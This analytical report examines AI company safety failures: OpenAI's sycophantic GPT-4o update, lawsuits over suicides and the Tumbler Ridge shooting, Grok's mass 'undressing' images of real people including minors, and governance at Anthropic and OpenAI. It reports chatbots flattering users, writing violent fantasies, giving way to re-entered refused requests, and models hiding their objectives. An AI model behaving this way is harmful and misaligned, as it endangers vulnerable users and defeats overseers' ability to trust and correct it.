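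In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. That month Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again. Users could now choose its personality.

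Turley's message is good evidence that competition shaped OpenAI's priorities, because he described the safer model's lack of warmth as a commercial problem only months after the company had learned of the harm a warmer model could do. The message does not show that OpenAI weakened any particular safeguard to reach its target of 5% more users. A company can attract users harmlessly, for example by making its chatbot better at arithmetic, and OpenAI was also adding safeguards that autumn, including alerts to parents.

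### Profit, a missing test or a misjudgement?

Usage figures helped decide the release of HH. Four employees told the Times that HH did better than other versions on user preference and return visits, and OpenAI concedes that it gave users' positive signals more weight than testers' doubts. The company's motives are less clear from this evidence.

OpenAI wanted return visits for commercial reasons, which supports the view that it put profit before safety. Georgetown Law adds that the update followed a run of departures from OpenAI's safety teams and a Financial Times report that the company had sharply reduced the time and resources for safety testing. But more time for the existing tests would probably not have helped, since HH passed them and none measured sycophancy. OpenAI also had no obvious financial reason to hurry, because it regarded HH as a fairly subtle update and a few weeks'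 delay would probably have cost it little. This weakens greed as an explanation for the release, but it also makes the decision to ignore the testers harder to excuse.

OpenAI's own account suggests that its release process lacked a test. The tests that could block a release mostly dealt with malicious users, and a fault in a model's personality could not formally block one. The software developer Willison (2025) compared the company's explanation to a good post-mortem after a computer outage, in which engineers trace the failure to a gap in their procedures and close it. OpenAI has since promised to treat such faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B test results look good.

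However, OpenAI did have a check that worked. OpenAI says its vibe check is meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss, and the testers did notice something wrong, but managers overruled them. OpenAI also had no automated test for sycophancy. It was still developing one three years after Anthropic had built its own, even though it had paid a firm to count its users hourly. A company that measures its sources of revenue more carefully than harm to people will tend to make this kind of mistake, even if nobody there chooses money over safety.

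The most plausible explanation for the release itself is therefore that OpenAI honestly misjudged what users wanted. The people in the trial did like HH, and a charity that trusted its users' ratings might have released it too. But commercial motives had helped make return visits a measure of success, and OpenAI had enough warnings about emotional dependence to know that this measure could be misleading.

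This explanation fits the return to GG less well. By then OpenAI knew about the sycophancy and accepted more of it to keep the gains in mathematics and coding. Those gains benefited users as well as helping to sell the product. OpenAI also promised to further change the model's training and instructions to make it less sycophantic. Whether it was right to keep GG in the meantime depends on how much those changes achieved, and on how many people would have avoided harm if OpenAI had gone back to a version before GG. OpenAI has not published figures for either.

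### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released HH, so HH had no part in his death. His parents' lawsuit, filed in San Francisco that August, mostly concerns earlier decisions about GPT-4o. The family alleges that Altman brought forward the model's May 2024 launch to compete with Google, and that this "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). The *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, similarly alleges that the company squeezed months of testing into one week. It quotes an employee as saying that colleagues had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

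If a jury accepts this, it will have strong evidence that competition influenced the launch. The family would still have to show that proper testing would have revealed that the model was dangerous for someone like Adam. OpenAI's tests a year later included questions about suicide, but short tests would miss how its safeguards weaken over long conversations.

In their *First Amended Complaint* of October 2025, the parents added the more serious allegation that OpenAI twice relaxed ChatGPT's rules on self-harm to keep users engaged.

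| Date | ChatGPT's instructions on self-harm, as the family describes them |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Refuse outright to answer |
| 8 May 2024 | Give users space "to feel heard and understood", never "change or quit the conversation", and do not encourage or enable self-harm |
| 12 February 2025 | "Take extra care in risky situations"; self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content |

Their lawyers say this turns a case about reckless indifference into one about intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages (Ostrovsky 2025, TIME). It could also help them prove the conscious disregard that California requires for punitive damages.

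The wording of the rules alone doesn't show why OpenAI changed them. A company might tell its chatbot to keep listening because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. TIME notes that the February 2025 rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. The family replies that an order never to leave the conversation made that ban unworkable. They say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, and that messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory, but someone whose distress was growing might have written more under any rules. Internal messages about why OpenAI made the changes would be better evidence than either side's interpretation of the rules.

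The family also alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). If software scored the messages but no employee had the job of acting on the scores, this could be true even though the Times found that OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of self-harm. In that case, OpenAI could say that nobody there knew about Adam, but it would have to explain why it collected warnings that nobody read.

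In its November 2025 answer to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI points to the more than 100 times that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help and says he told the chatbot he had repeatedly reached out to people around him, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also relies on its terms of use, which prohibit asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This is a weak moral defence, since such a clause does nothing to protect a suicidal teenager. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the family quoted selectively from the chats and says it has given the court the transcripts under seal. The number of referrals matters less than what ChatGPT wrote between them. The family alleges that the chatbot also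 discouraged Adam from letting his relatives see how ill he was.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that the Raines' lawsuit and 12 others over ChatGPT and mental health be coordinated, so that the parties could share evidence and argue common legal questions together, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the families' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

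By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The family in that report lost a 15-year-old son in April 2026, two months after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so the litigation is no longer only about that model. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families argue that OpenAI designed the chatbot to favour emotional intimacy over safety, and that this is a product defect.

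## Warnings inside the company: Grok's image editing and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI's testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong with version HH. In two other cases, employees reportedly gave more definite warnings. Staff at Elon Musk's companies worried about the images his chatbot, Grok, could produce, weeks before users began using it to digitally undress strangers. At OpenAI, employees debated whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user who went on to kill eight people.

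### Grok before the surge

Musk's AI company, xAI, has since become a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Its chatbot, Grok, works inside Musk's social network, X, where users can tag it in a public post and get a public reply. Most image generators show a picture only to the person who requested it, but Grok could show it to everyone reading the thread, including the person in the picture.

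Musk wanted Grok to have fewer restrictions than its rivals. In August 2025 he defended its "spicy mode", which allows sexual content, by saying that such a mode had helped earlier technologies like VHS succeed. In *Elon Musk's xAI under fire for failing to rein in 'digital undressing'*, Gold cites a source who says Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring". The same source says Musk objected to restrictions on Grok's image and video generator at a meeting in the weeks before the surge. Another source told Gold that employees had consistently raised concerns about inappropriate content from Grok, including with Musk.

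Around the time of that meeting, three people who had worked on safety at xAI, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. Gold gives no reasons for their departures, which may have been unrelated to the image tool. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that the safety team had only two or three members for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

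Most of these accounts come from unnamed people and concern inappropriate content in general. The most specific warning became public in November 2025, when the news site The Information reported that staff at X feared the image generator could spread illegal or harmful pictures. It also reported that X had laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on safety. People inside Musk's companies had therefore identified the kind of harm that followed, although these reports do not establish what they told Musk or when.

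### How many images?

Grok's image generation and editing features reached all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Late that month, many users discovered they could tag Grok under someone's photograph and ask it to change the person's clothes. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thinks the trend may have begun with adult performers who requested sexualised pictures of themselves for marketing. Almost immediately, other users made similar requests for pictures of women who had never consented.

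AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images of people, 53% showed them in underwear, bikinis or similarly little clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of the images showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger.

The best-known estimate comes from deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh. For 24 hours in early January, she analysed the images that the Grok account posted on X. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, or 85% of everything the account generated. The five other leading websites for sexualised deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

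At that rate, Grok would have produced about 160,000 such images in a day. But Oh measured only one day, at the height of the trend, and her category includes suggestive pictures that were lawful or that people requested of themselves. In December Copyleaks had estimated that Grok was producing about one non-consensual sexualised image a minute, or 1,440 a day, less than a hundredth of Oh's figure. Copyleaks measured earlier and used a narrower definition, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much abuse grew.

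### Was the paywall a safeguard?

On 1 January, an X user complained that Grok's image-editing feature did not properly protect children. An xAI employee replied that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails. Two days later, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. He was blaming users, as OpenAI did when it said that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT. But Grok made and posted these pictures, and the company did not have to guess what users intended because they openly stated what they wanted.

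On 9 January xAI restricted image generation and editing to paying subscribers. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the company's stated purpose was to stop anonymous users from abusing the tool. Subscribers leave card details, which could help police find an offender. The British prime minister's spokesperson replied that the change turned the creation of unlawful images "into a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children and a victim of such images, called it "a money grab".

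The paywall reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature and probably deterred some of those who remained, but it did not restrict what the images could show. St. Clair told Nolan that many of the accounts targeting her already had verified status, which X sells for $8 a month. Henry Ajder, a British expert on deepfakes, pointed out that people can give false details and use temporary payment methods. He added that identifying an offender helps only after the tool has made the image.

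The case that xAI introduced the paywall for quick revenue is also weak. If 100,000 people had subscribed just to keep the feature, they would have brought in $800,000 a month, very little compared with the cost of losing access to a large country. Without figures for new subscriptions, nobody outside the company can tell how much it earned. A stronger objection to the paywall is that xAI had a better option. On 14 January, five days after the paywall began, X announced that it would block the abusive edits for everyone, including subscribers. If its engineers could do that then, they could probably have switched the feature off on 9 January while they built the block. The paywall looks most like an attempt to calm regulators while keeping the feature for the customers who mattered most to the company.

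### The block that did not hold

Pressure from governments grew quickly. The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok. Indonesia blocked the chatbot on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January.

On 14 January X said it had introduced technical measures to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such pictures are illegal.

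On 26 January reporters tested these promises with a photograph of a colleague who had agreed to the test. CBS News' *X, Grok AI still allow users to digitally undress people without consent* reports that Grok still produced images of the colleague in a transparent bikini, for verified X users and in the free standalone app. It did so when the reporters connected from Britain and when their connections appeared to come from Belgium and the United States. Grok's response included an acknowledgement that it did not know who was in the picture or whether that person had consented.

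X could argue that its promise about editing covered the Grok account, not the standalone app. Few victims would care about this distinction, since a user could make a picture in the app and post it on X. If the free app was equally permissive on 9 January, it also undermines the case for the paywall as either a safeguard or a source of income.

When journalists asked xAI about the images, they received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies". In November 2026 SpaceXSI told the Associated Press that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent", that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it closes offenders' accounts and notifies the police. Whether the response was prompt depends on the date it is measured from. An employee acknowledged the problem on 1 January, and the company imposed its first general restriction eight days later.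 At the rate Oh measured, Grok would have produced about 1.3 million sexualised images in that time. If the response is measured from the staff warnings that The Information reported the previous November, the company had at least five weeks to act before the first restriction.

Regulators have been slow to reach conclusions. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on the day of the CBS test, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome in December 2026. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its own investigation in October. European law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year, but according to Vergnolle's research, its three reports never assessed Grok. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle, citing campaigners' research, says Grok generated at least 23,000 such images. A separate European ban on AI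 tools that undress people took effect in early December.

### The account OpenAI closed

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in British Columbia. According to one of the later lawsuits, the system labeled the activity "gun violence activity and planning". Employees discussed whether to alert the police, but OpenAI closed the account without alerting them or anyone else.

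Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the local secondary school before killing herself. She also wounded about two dozen people.

OpenAI tried to keep Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT under seal, but a federal judge ruled in December that most of the quoted passages should become public. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed*, reports that she told ChatGPT in December 2024 that she wanted to carry out "a historical shooting". In May 2025, a month before OpenAI closed the account, ChatGPT was writing scenes for her in which victims in a shopping mall begged for their lives. Several months before the attack, she told it that she owned semi-automatic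 rifles, possibly on her second account.

In a motion to dismiss the lawsuits, OpenAI accuses the victims' lawyers of quoting selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by the company's count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The refusals are less reassuring than they sound, because she often got what she wanted by entering the same request again, so each one may have delayed her by only a few seconds. Each refusal was also a sign to the company that something was wrong.

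### How dangerous must a user seem?

OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A threat is credible if the user seems able and willing to carry it out, and imminent if the user seems likely to do so soon. OpenAI decided in 2025 that Van Rootselaar's account did not meet its threshold.

A company has good reasons to set a high bar for reporting users to the police. Some people who have violent thoughts but would not act on them will stop asking for help if they expect a police visit. Officers who arrive at the home of a frightened or mentally ill person can make matters worse. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, warned in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* that overly strict rules could make chatbots less useful to the people who need them. He also said it is often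 unclear what causes someone to commit an atrocity.

The main difficulty is that attackers are extremely rare. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 20 of whom will attack somebody within a year. Software flags 18 of the 20, but it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, or about 100,000 people. The company can report everyone the software flags, or have employees read the conversations and report only the more serious cases.

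| Whom the company reports | Future attackers reported | Other people reported | Reports per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone the software flags | 18 | 100,000 | 5,557 |
| Users who pose a credible threat | 14 | 1,000 | 72 |
| Users who pose a credible and imminent threat | 5 | 50 | 11 |

Suppose the police can prevent one in four of the attacks they hear about, and each attack would kill one person, with a life valued at $10 million as before. If the company stops requiring threats to be imminent, it reports nine more attackers, and the police prevent 2.25 more deaths on average, a benefit of $22.5 million. The company also reports 950 more harmless people. The change is worthwhile unless the average mistaken report does more than about $24,000 of harm.

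Reporting everyone the software flags would prevent only one more death but add 99,000 mistaken reports. That would be worthwhile only if each mistake did less than about $100 of harm, and a single police visit probably does more. Officers also could not investigate 100,000 reports properly, so they would prevent a smaller share of the attacks.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how well the reviewers can tell fantasy from planning. But the example shows that the risk of false alarms is a strong argument against reporting every flag and a much weaker one against reporting only the accounts that trained reviewers consider credible threats. According to the families, OpenAI's investigators considered Van Rootselaar a credible threat.

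The requirement of imminence is also hard to defend for a planned attack, because it excludes the early warnings that could do the most good. The shooting was eight months away in June 2025, so OpenAI was literally right if it thought then that no attack was imminent. But a warning at that point would have given the police eight months to investigate, talk to the family and look for weapons.

Nobody can be sure that a report would have saved anyone. The police had already visited the family's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily taken away the family's guns. Officers might have filed OpenAI's report without acting on it, or they might have taken it more seriously than a report about a stranger because they knew the teenager had lived in a house with guns.

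### Who overruled whom?

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. They allege that the safety team urged management to notify the police and that management refused. They also call GPT-4o a defective product, built to elaborate on users' violent thoughts instead of challenging them.

In September another 30 people who were present at the shooting filed suits with a more damaging allegation. They claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They say that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman approved it. The complaint makes this claim "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove directly.

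Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, not to Lehane, and that public relations played no part. His denial is specific enough for the families' lawyers to test against internal messages. In his statement to NPR, though, he did not say who made the decision or why.

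One of the new complaints also points out that OpenAI called the police in November 2025 over a threat to its own staff, although it saw no sign of an attack in progress. This shows that OpenAI does not treat privacy as absolute. It proves less about June 2025, because police know where to go when the threat is against a known building.

OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, and denies having the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens "a readily identifiable person". Many of the violent scenes in the published logs were set in malls and schools and had imaginary victims, so even a therapist might not have had to report them under that rule. But this argument concerns only legal duty. In April, Altman apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

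### What changed afterwards

After the first lawsuits, OpenAI said it had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress and now connected people with local support. Altman promised to work with governments to prevent another such attack. OpenAI published a rule that month that still required the risk to be imminent before it would notify the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require companies to report violent threats, because the people who check the safety systems also profit from the product.

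OpenAI had made a more important change before the attack, in late 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards and began moving users away from GPT-4o. After ChatGPT gave her a series of cautious replies, Van Rootselaar complained about the new version and said she would use another company's AI. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

This is rare evidence of a safeguard's effect on a dangerous user. It supports OpenAI's claim, which the victims' lawyers dispute, that the update made violent content harder to get. It also illustrates the company's argument that users may go elsewhere if a chatbot becomes stricter. But the safeguard did not prevent the attack, which followed within months. A user can remain dangerous after a chatbot stops feeding their fantasies, so a company that improves its chatbot's replies still has to decide when to call the police.

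### What each company knew and could have done

OpenAI knew more than xAI about who might cause harm, but it was less certain that harm would occur. It had an account, a history of violent conversations and, if the families are right, its own investigators' judgement that the threat was credible, but it still had to predict what one teenager would do. By early January, xAI did not have to predict harm, because its chatbot was already publishing the pictures on its sister company's network. Anyone could count them there, and each non-consensual image harmed somebody as soon as it appeared.

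The problem of false alarms was therefore much smaller for xAI. In Oh's sample, switching off the Grok account's images would have stopped 85 sexualised pictures for every 15 others. A narrower filter would have blocked fewer harmless pictures. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that developers can build filters that check whether a picture shows a child and make the AI more cautious. He said the drawbacks are slower responses, more computing and some wrongly refused requests. These drawbacks are small compared with the harm. xAI's own rules already prohibited pornographic likenesses of people and the sexualisation of children.

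Making one report to the Canadian police would have taken OpenAI almost no money or effort. A general policy of reporting similar accounts would have required more reviewers and sent the police to many harmless people. Even so, it is hard to see why OpenAI could not report the few cases that alarmed its own specialists.

The evidence of a commercial motive is more direct at xAI. Musk publicly linked sexual content to the success of new technologies, and he pressed for fewer restrictions on the image tool. Virginia and Oregon allege in lawsuits that his companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Grok's user numbers jumped in December 2025. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a Le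 Monde report that Vergnolle cites. None of this proves that he allowed the abuse for money. He has long objected to what he regards as censorship, and might have wanted the same loose rules even if the product earned nothing.

At OpenAI, outsiders can only infer a commercial motive. Marple said he had seen only "incompetence and greed" in the company's behaviour, but he worked there in 2024, before the decision not to tell the police, and incompetence alone would explain that decision. OpenAI had already closed Van Rootselaar's account, so it had no revenue from her to protect. A commercial motive would have to be broader, such as a fear that users would leave if they learned that OpenAI reported conversations to the police, or that bad publicity would disturb investors before a stock market listing. But silence was a poor way to protect the company's reputation, because the news that OpenAI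 had known and said nothing was bound to do more damage than a report to the police.

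## Investors, company structure and decisions that cost money

Investors can encourage a company to take risks without asking it to. Managers know what growth investors expect, employees own shares, and a listed company must publish its results every three months. How much this matters depends on who controls the company. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it unusually easy to examine how it is controlled.

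### How investors can affect safety

OpenAI relies on investors to cover its losses, so if delaying a model slows sales growth, the company may have to sell shares at a lower price in its next funding round. Investors who elect directors have more direct influence, because directors can replace a cautious chief executive.

Employees are investors too. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion of its stock, an average of about $44 million each. A safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Staff could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth depended on the later share price. But people who are already rich can more easily afford to object or resign.

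Quarterly reporting makes a short delay more visible. Suppose a new model would bring in $40 million a day, and its maker postpones the release by 30 days, from 16 September to 16 October. The company loses $1.2 billion in sales, half of it in the quarter that ends on 30 September. For a company the size of Anthropic, $600 million is about 3.5% of a quarter's revenue, but losing it can turn a reported profit into a loss.

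Shareholders can also sue, but a suit over a model held back for testing would probably fail even at an ordinary company, because American courts rarely second-guess directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest. Directors have less freedom when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says that Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. Lawsuits can also favour safety, because a company that tells shareholders its safeguards work when it knows they don't may have to compensate them when the truth comes out and the share price falls.

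### What a public benefit corporation owes the public

If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic and OpenAI are, its directors could have refused Musk's offer with less legal risk, because they could have weighed the public's interests against the price. But Delaware law, which governs both AI companies, does not specify how much weight each interest should get. It protects any balance that informed, disinterested directors choose, unless no person of sound judgment would approve it.

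Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty. At a listed company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Someone harmed by a chatbot cannot sue to enforce it without buying stock. The legal form therefore allows directors to be cautious at shareholders' expense but does little to make them do so.

### Who controls Anthropic?

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's founders saw few outside laws restraining AI companies and designed a legal structure to commit their own company to safety while still making profits for investors.

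The main part of that structure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Ortutay's account of the seven seats shows why the word "generally" matters.

| Directors | Who chooses them |
|---|---|
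| Three | The trust |
| Three | Shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% of the vote |
| One | The trust nominates, but a board committee that the founders are expected to control must consent |

If the founders and the trust disagree about a release, each side can count on the three directors it chose. Both sides accepted the seventh, whom the trust cannot dismiss without the committee's consent. Gadinis adds that the trust has no say in everyday decisions. If it disagrees with one, it has to replace directors, and it may not be able to replace a majority.

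The seven founders' 50.1% of the vote comes from a single share with no economic value, held by a company they own. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic wanted to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that the founders keep this vote even if they give away nearly all their ordinary shares. It lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the share, its vote follows that of the public shareholders.

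Anthropic warns buyers of its shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes. Amazon and Google, which are among its largest business partners, hold shares with no vote except where the law requires one. The structure therefore protects a founder who wants to delay a model that shareholders want released. If the founders themselves act against the public interest, it protects the public only as far as the trust is able and willing to resist them.

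It may not resist for long. NPR reports that all seven founders, together with a majority of shareholders' votes, can dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to spend two more months testing a model. Founders and employees also have the most money at stake in the share price. However, a single founder could block the dissolution, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose if the share price fell, but a founder with charities to support still has reason to want a high price.

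The four current trustees are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. Its members may still be good at recognising when managers are rationalising, which takes no knowledge of machine learning.

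Outside shareholders would find it hard to enforce the trust agreement in court. They must hold at least 10% of a defined group of voting shares for a year before suing, and keep them until the case ends, according to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have their own rights to enforce the agreement.

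### What Anthropic told buyers about safety and profit

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says people inside the company share this concern. It also warns that its models do a growing part of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to control it. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, and Anthropic says its ability to measure how well they are aligned may decline. It also says the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

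These warnings are candid, but every company has a legal reason to list its risks, because shareholders cannot easily accuse it of hiding a danger it disclosed. The filing is also written for investors, which limits what it covers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

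Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic sees its models' growing role in its own research as both seriously dangerous and necessary to stay in business.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will not slow down alone, which is a weaker promise. On that reading, the two statements would conflict if Anthropic had to choose between waiting and keeping up with a careless competitor.

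Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power had reached $895.4 billion, according to an amended filing reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of short-term computing contracts.

Sharma suggests that every AI company should calculate what a 90-day delay would cost before it approves a launch. If such a delay cost Anthropic a fifth of one quarter's revenue, the loss would be $3.4 billion. According to Mowshowitz, the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It then sold 956 million new shares at $83 each, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The delay would use less than 2% of the two sums combined. But if it led investors to value the company 10% lower,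 shareholders would lose more than $100 billion on paper.

Anthropic could easily pay for a three-month delay, and most of the pressure against one would come from the share price. A delay of several years would be harder to fund, because the computing commitments would continue after the cash ran out. Founders who hold a majority of votes can ignore the share price, and investors have often accepted such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that technology companies that listed with unequal voting rights outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

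### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a commercial arm. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an agreement with California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, even one that meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

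| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Overseeing body | Long-Term Benefit Trust | OpenAI Foundation |
| Directors it can appoint | Three of seven, and a fourth with consent | All |
| Its stake in the company | None | 26% |
| Who first decides whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive and a safety officer | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Explicit power to stop a release | Unclear | Yes, through its safety committee |

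OpenAI's overseers have more formal power than Anthropic's, but they also have more to lose. Private investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion by May 2026, which made the foundation's stake worth about $220 billion. A safety decision that cut the company's value by 10% would therefore leave the foundation with $22 billion less for charity. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

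OpenAI's history shows that a legal power may be useless if employees and investors refuse to accept its use. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Employees had a financial motive, because they were about to sell shares at a high price, but many were also loyal to Altman and angry that the board had explained so little. A later review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.

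Even so, directors elsewhere may have learned to avoid such a fight. According to a paper described in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's board hurt investors and defeated its own purpose, because Altman stayed while the safety-minded directors and several leading safety researchers left. An Anthropic trustee considering removing directors over a release would have to expect a similar revolt, from employees with far more money at stake.

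Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later started a competitor, sued the company and Altman in 2024. He accused them of breaking OpenAI's founding agreement by putting profit before AI safety. OpenAI replied that he was trying to slow down a rival. Twelve former employees told the court that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots. After a trial that began in April 2026, the jury found for OpenAI on 18 May because Musk had missed the deadline for bringing his claims.

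The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether OpenAI betrayed its mission. During the trial, the judge also ruled that the danger of human extinction was outside the scope of the case. The attorney general's agreement has constrained OpenAI more than the lawsuit has.

### Has restraint cost the companies anything?

A company's legal structure is weak evidence of what it will do when safety is expensive. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". One way to apply this test is to look for decisions that lose a company money or slow it down. Such a decision is good evidence of restraint if the company expected the loss or delay and a purely selfish company would have chosen differently. The same standard should apply to accusations. A weakened safeguard is stronger evidence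 against a company if the change earned money and had no other good reason.

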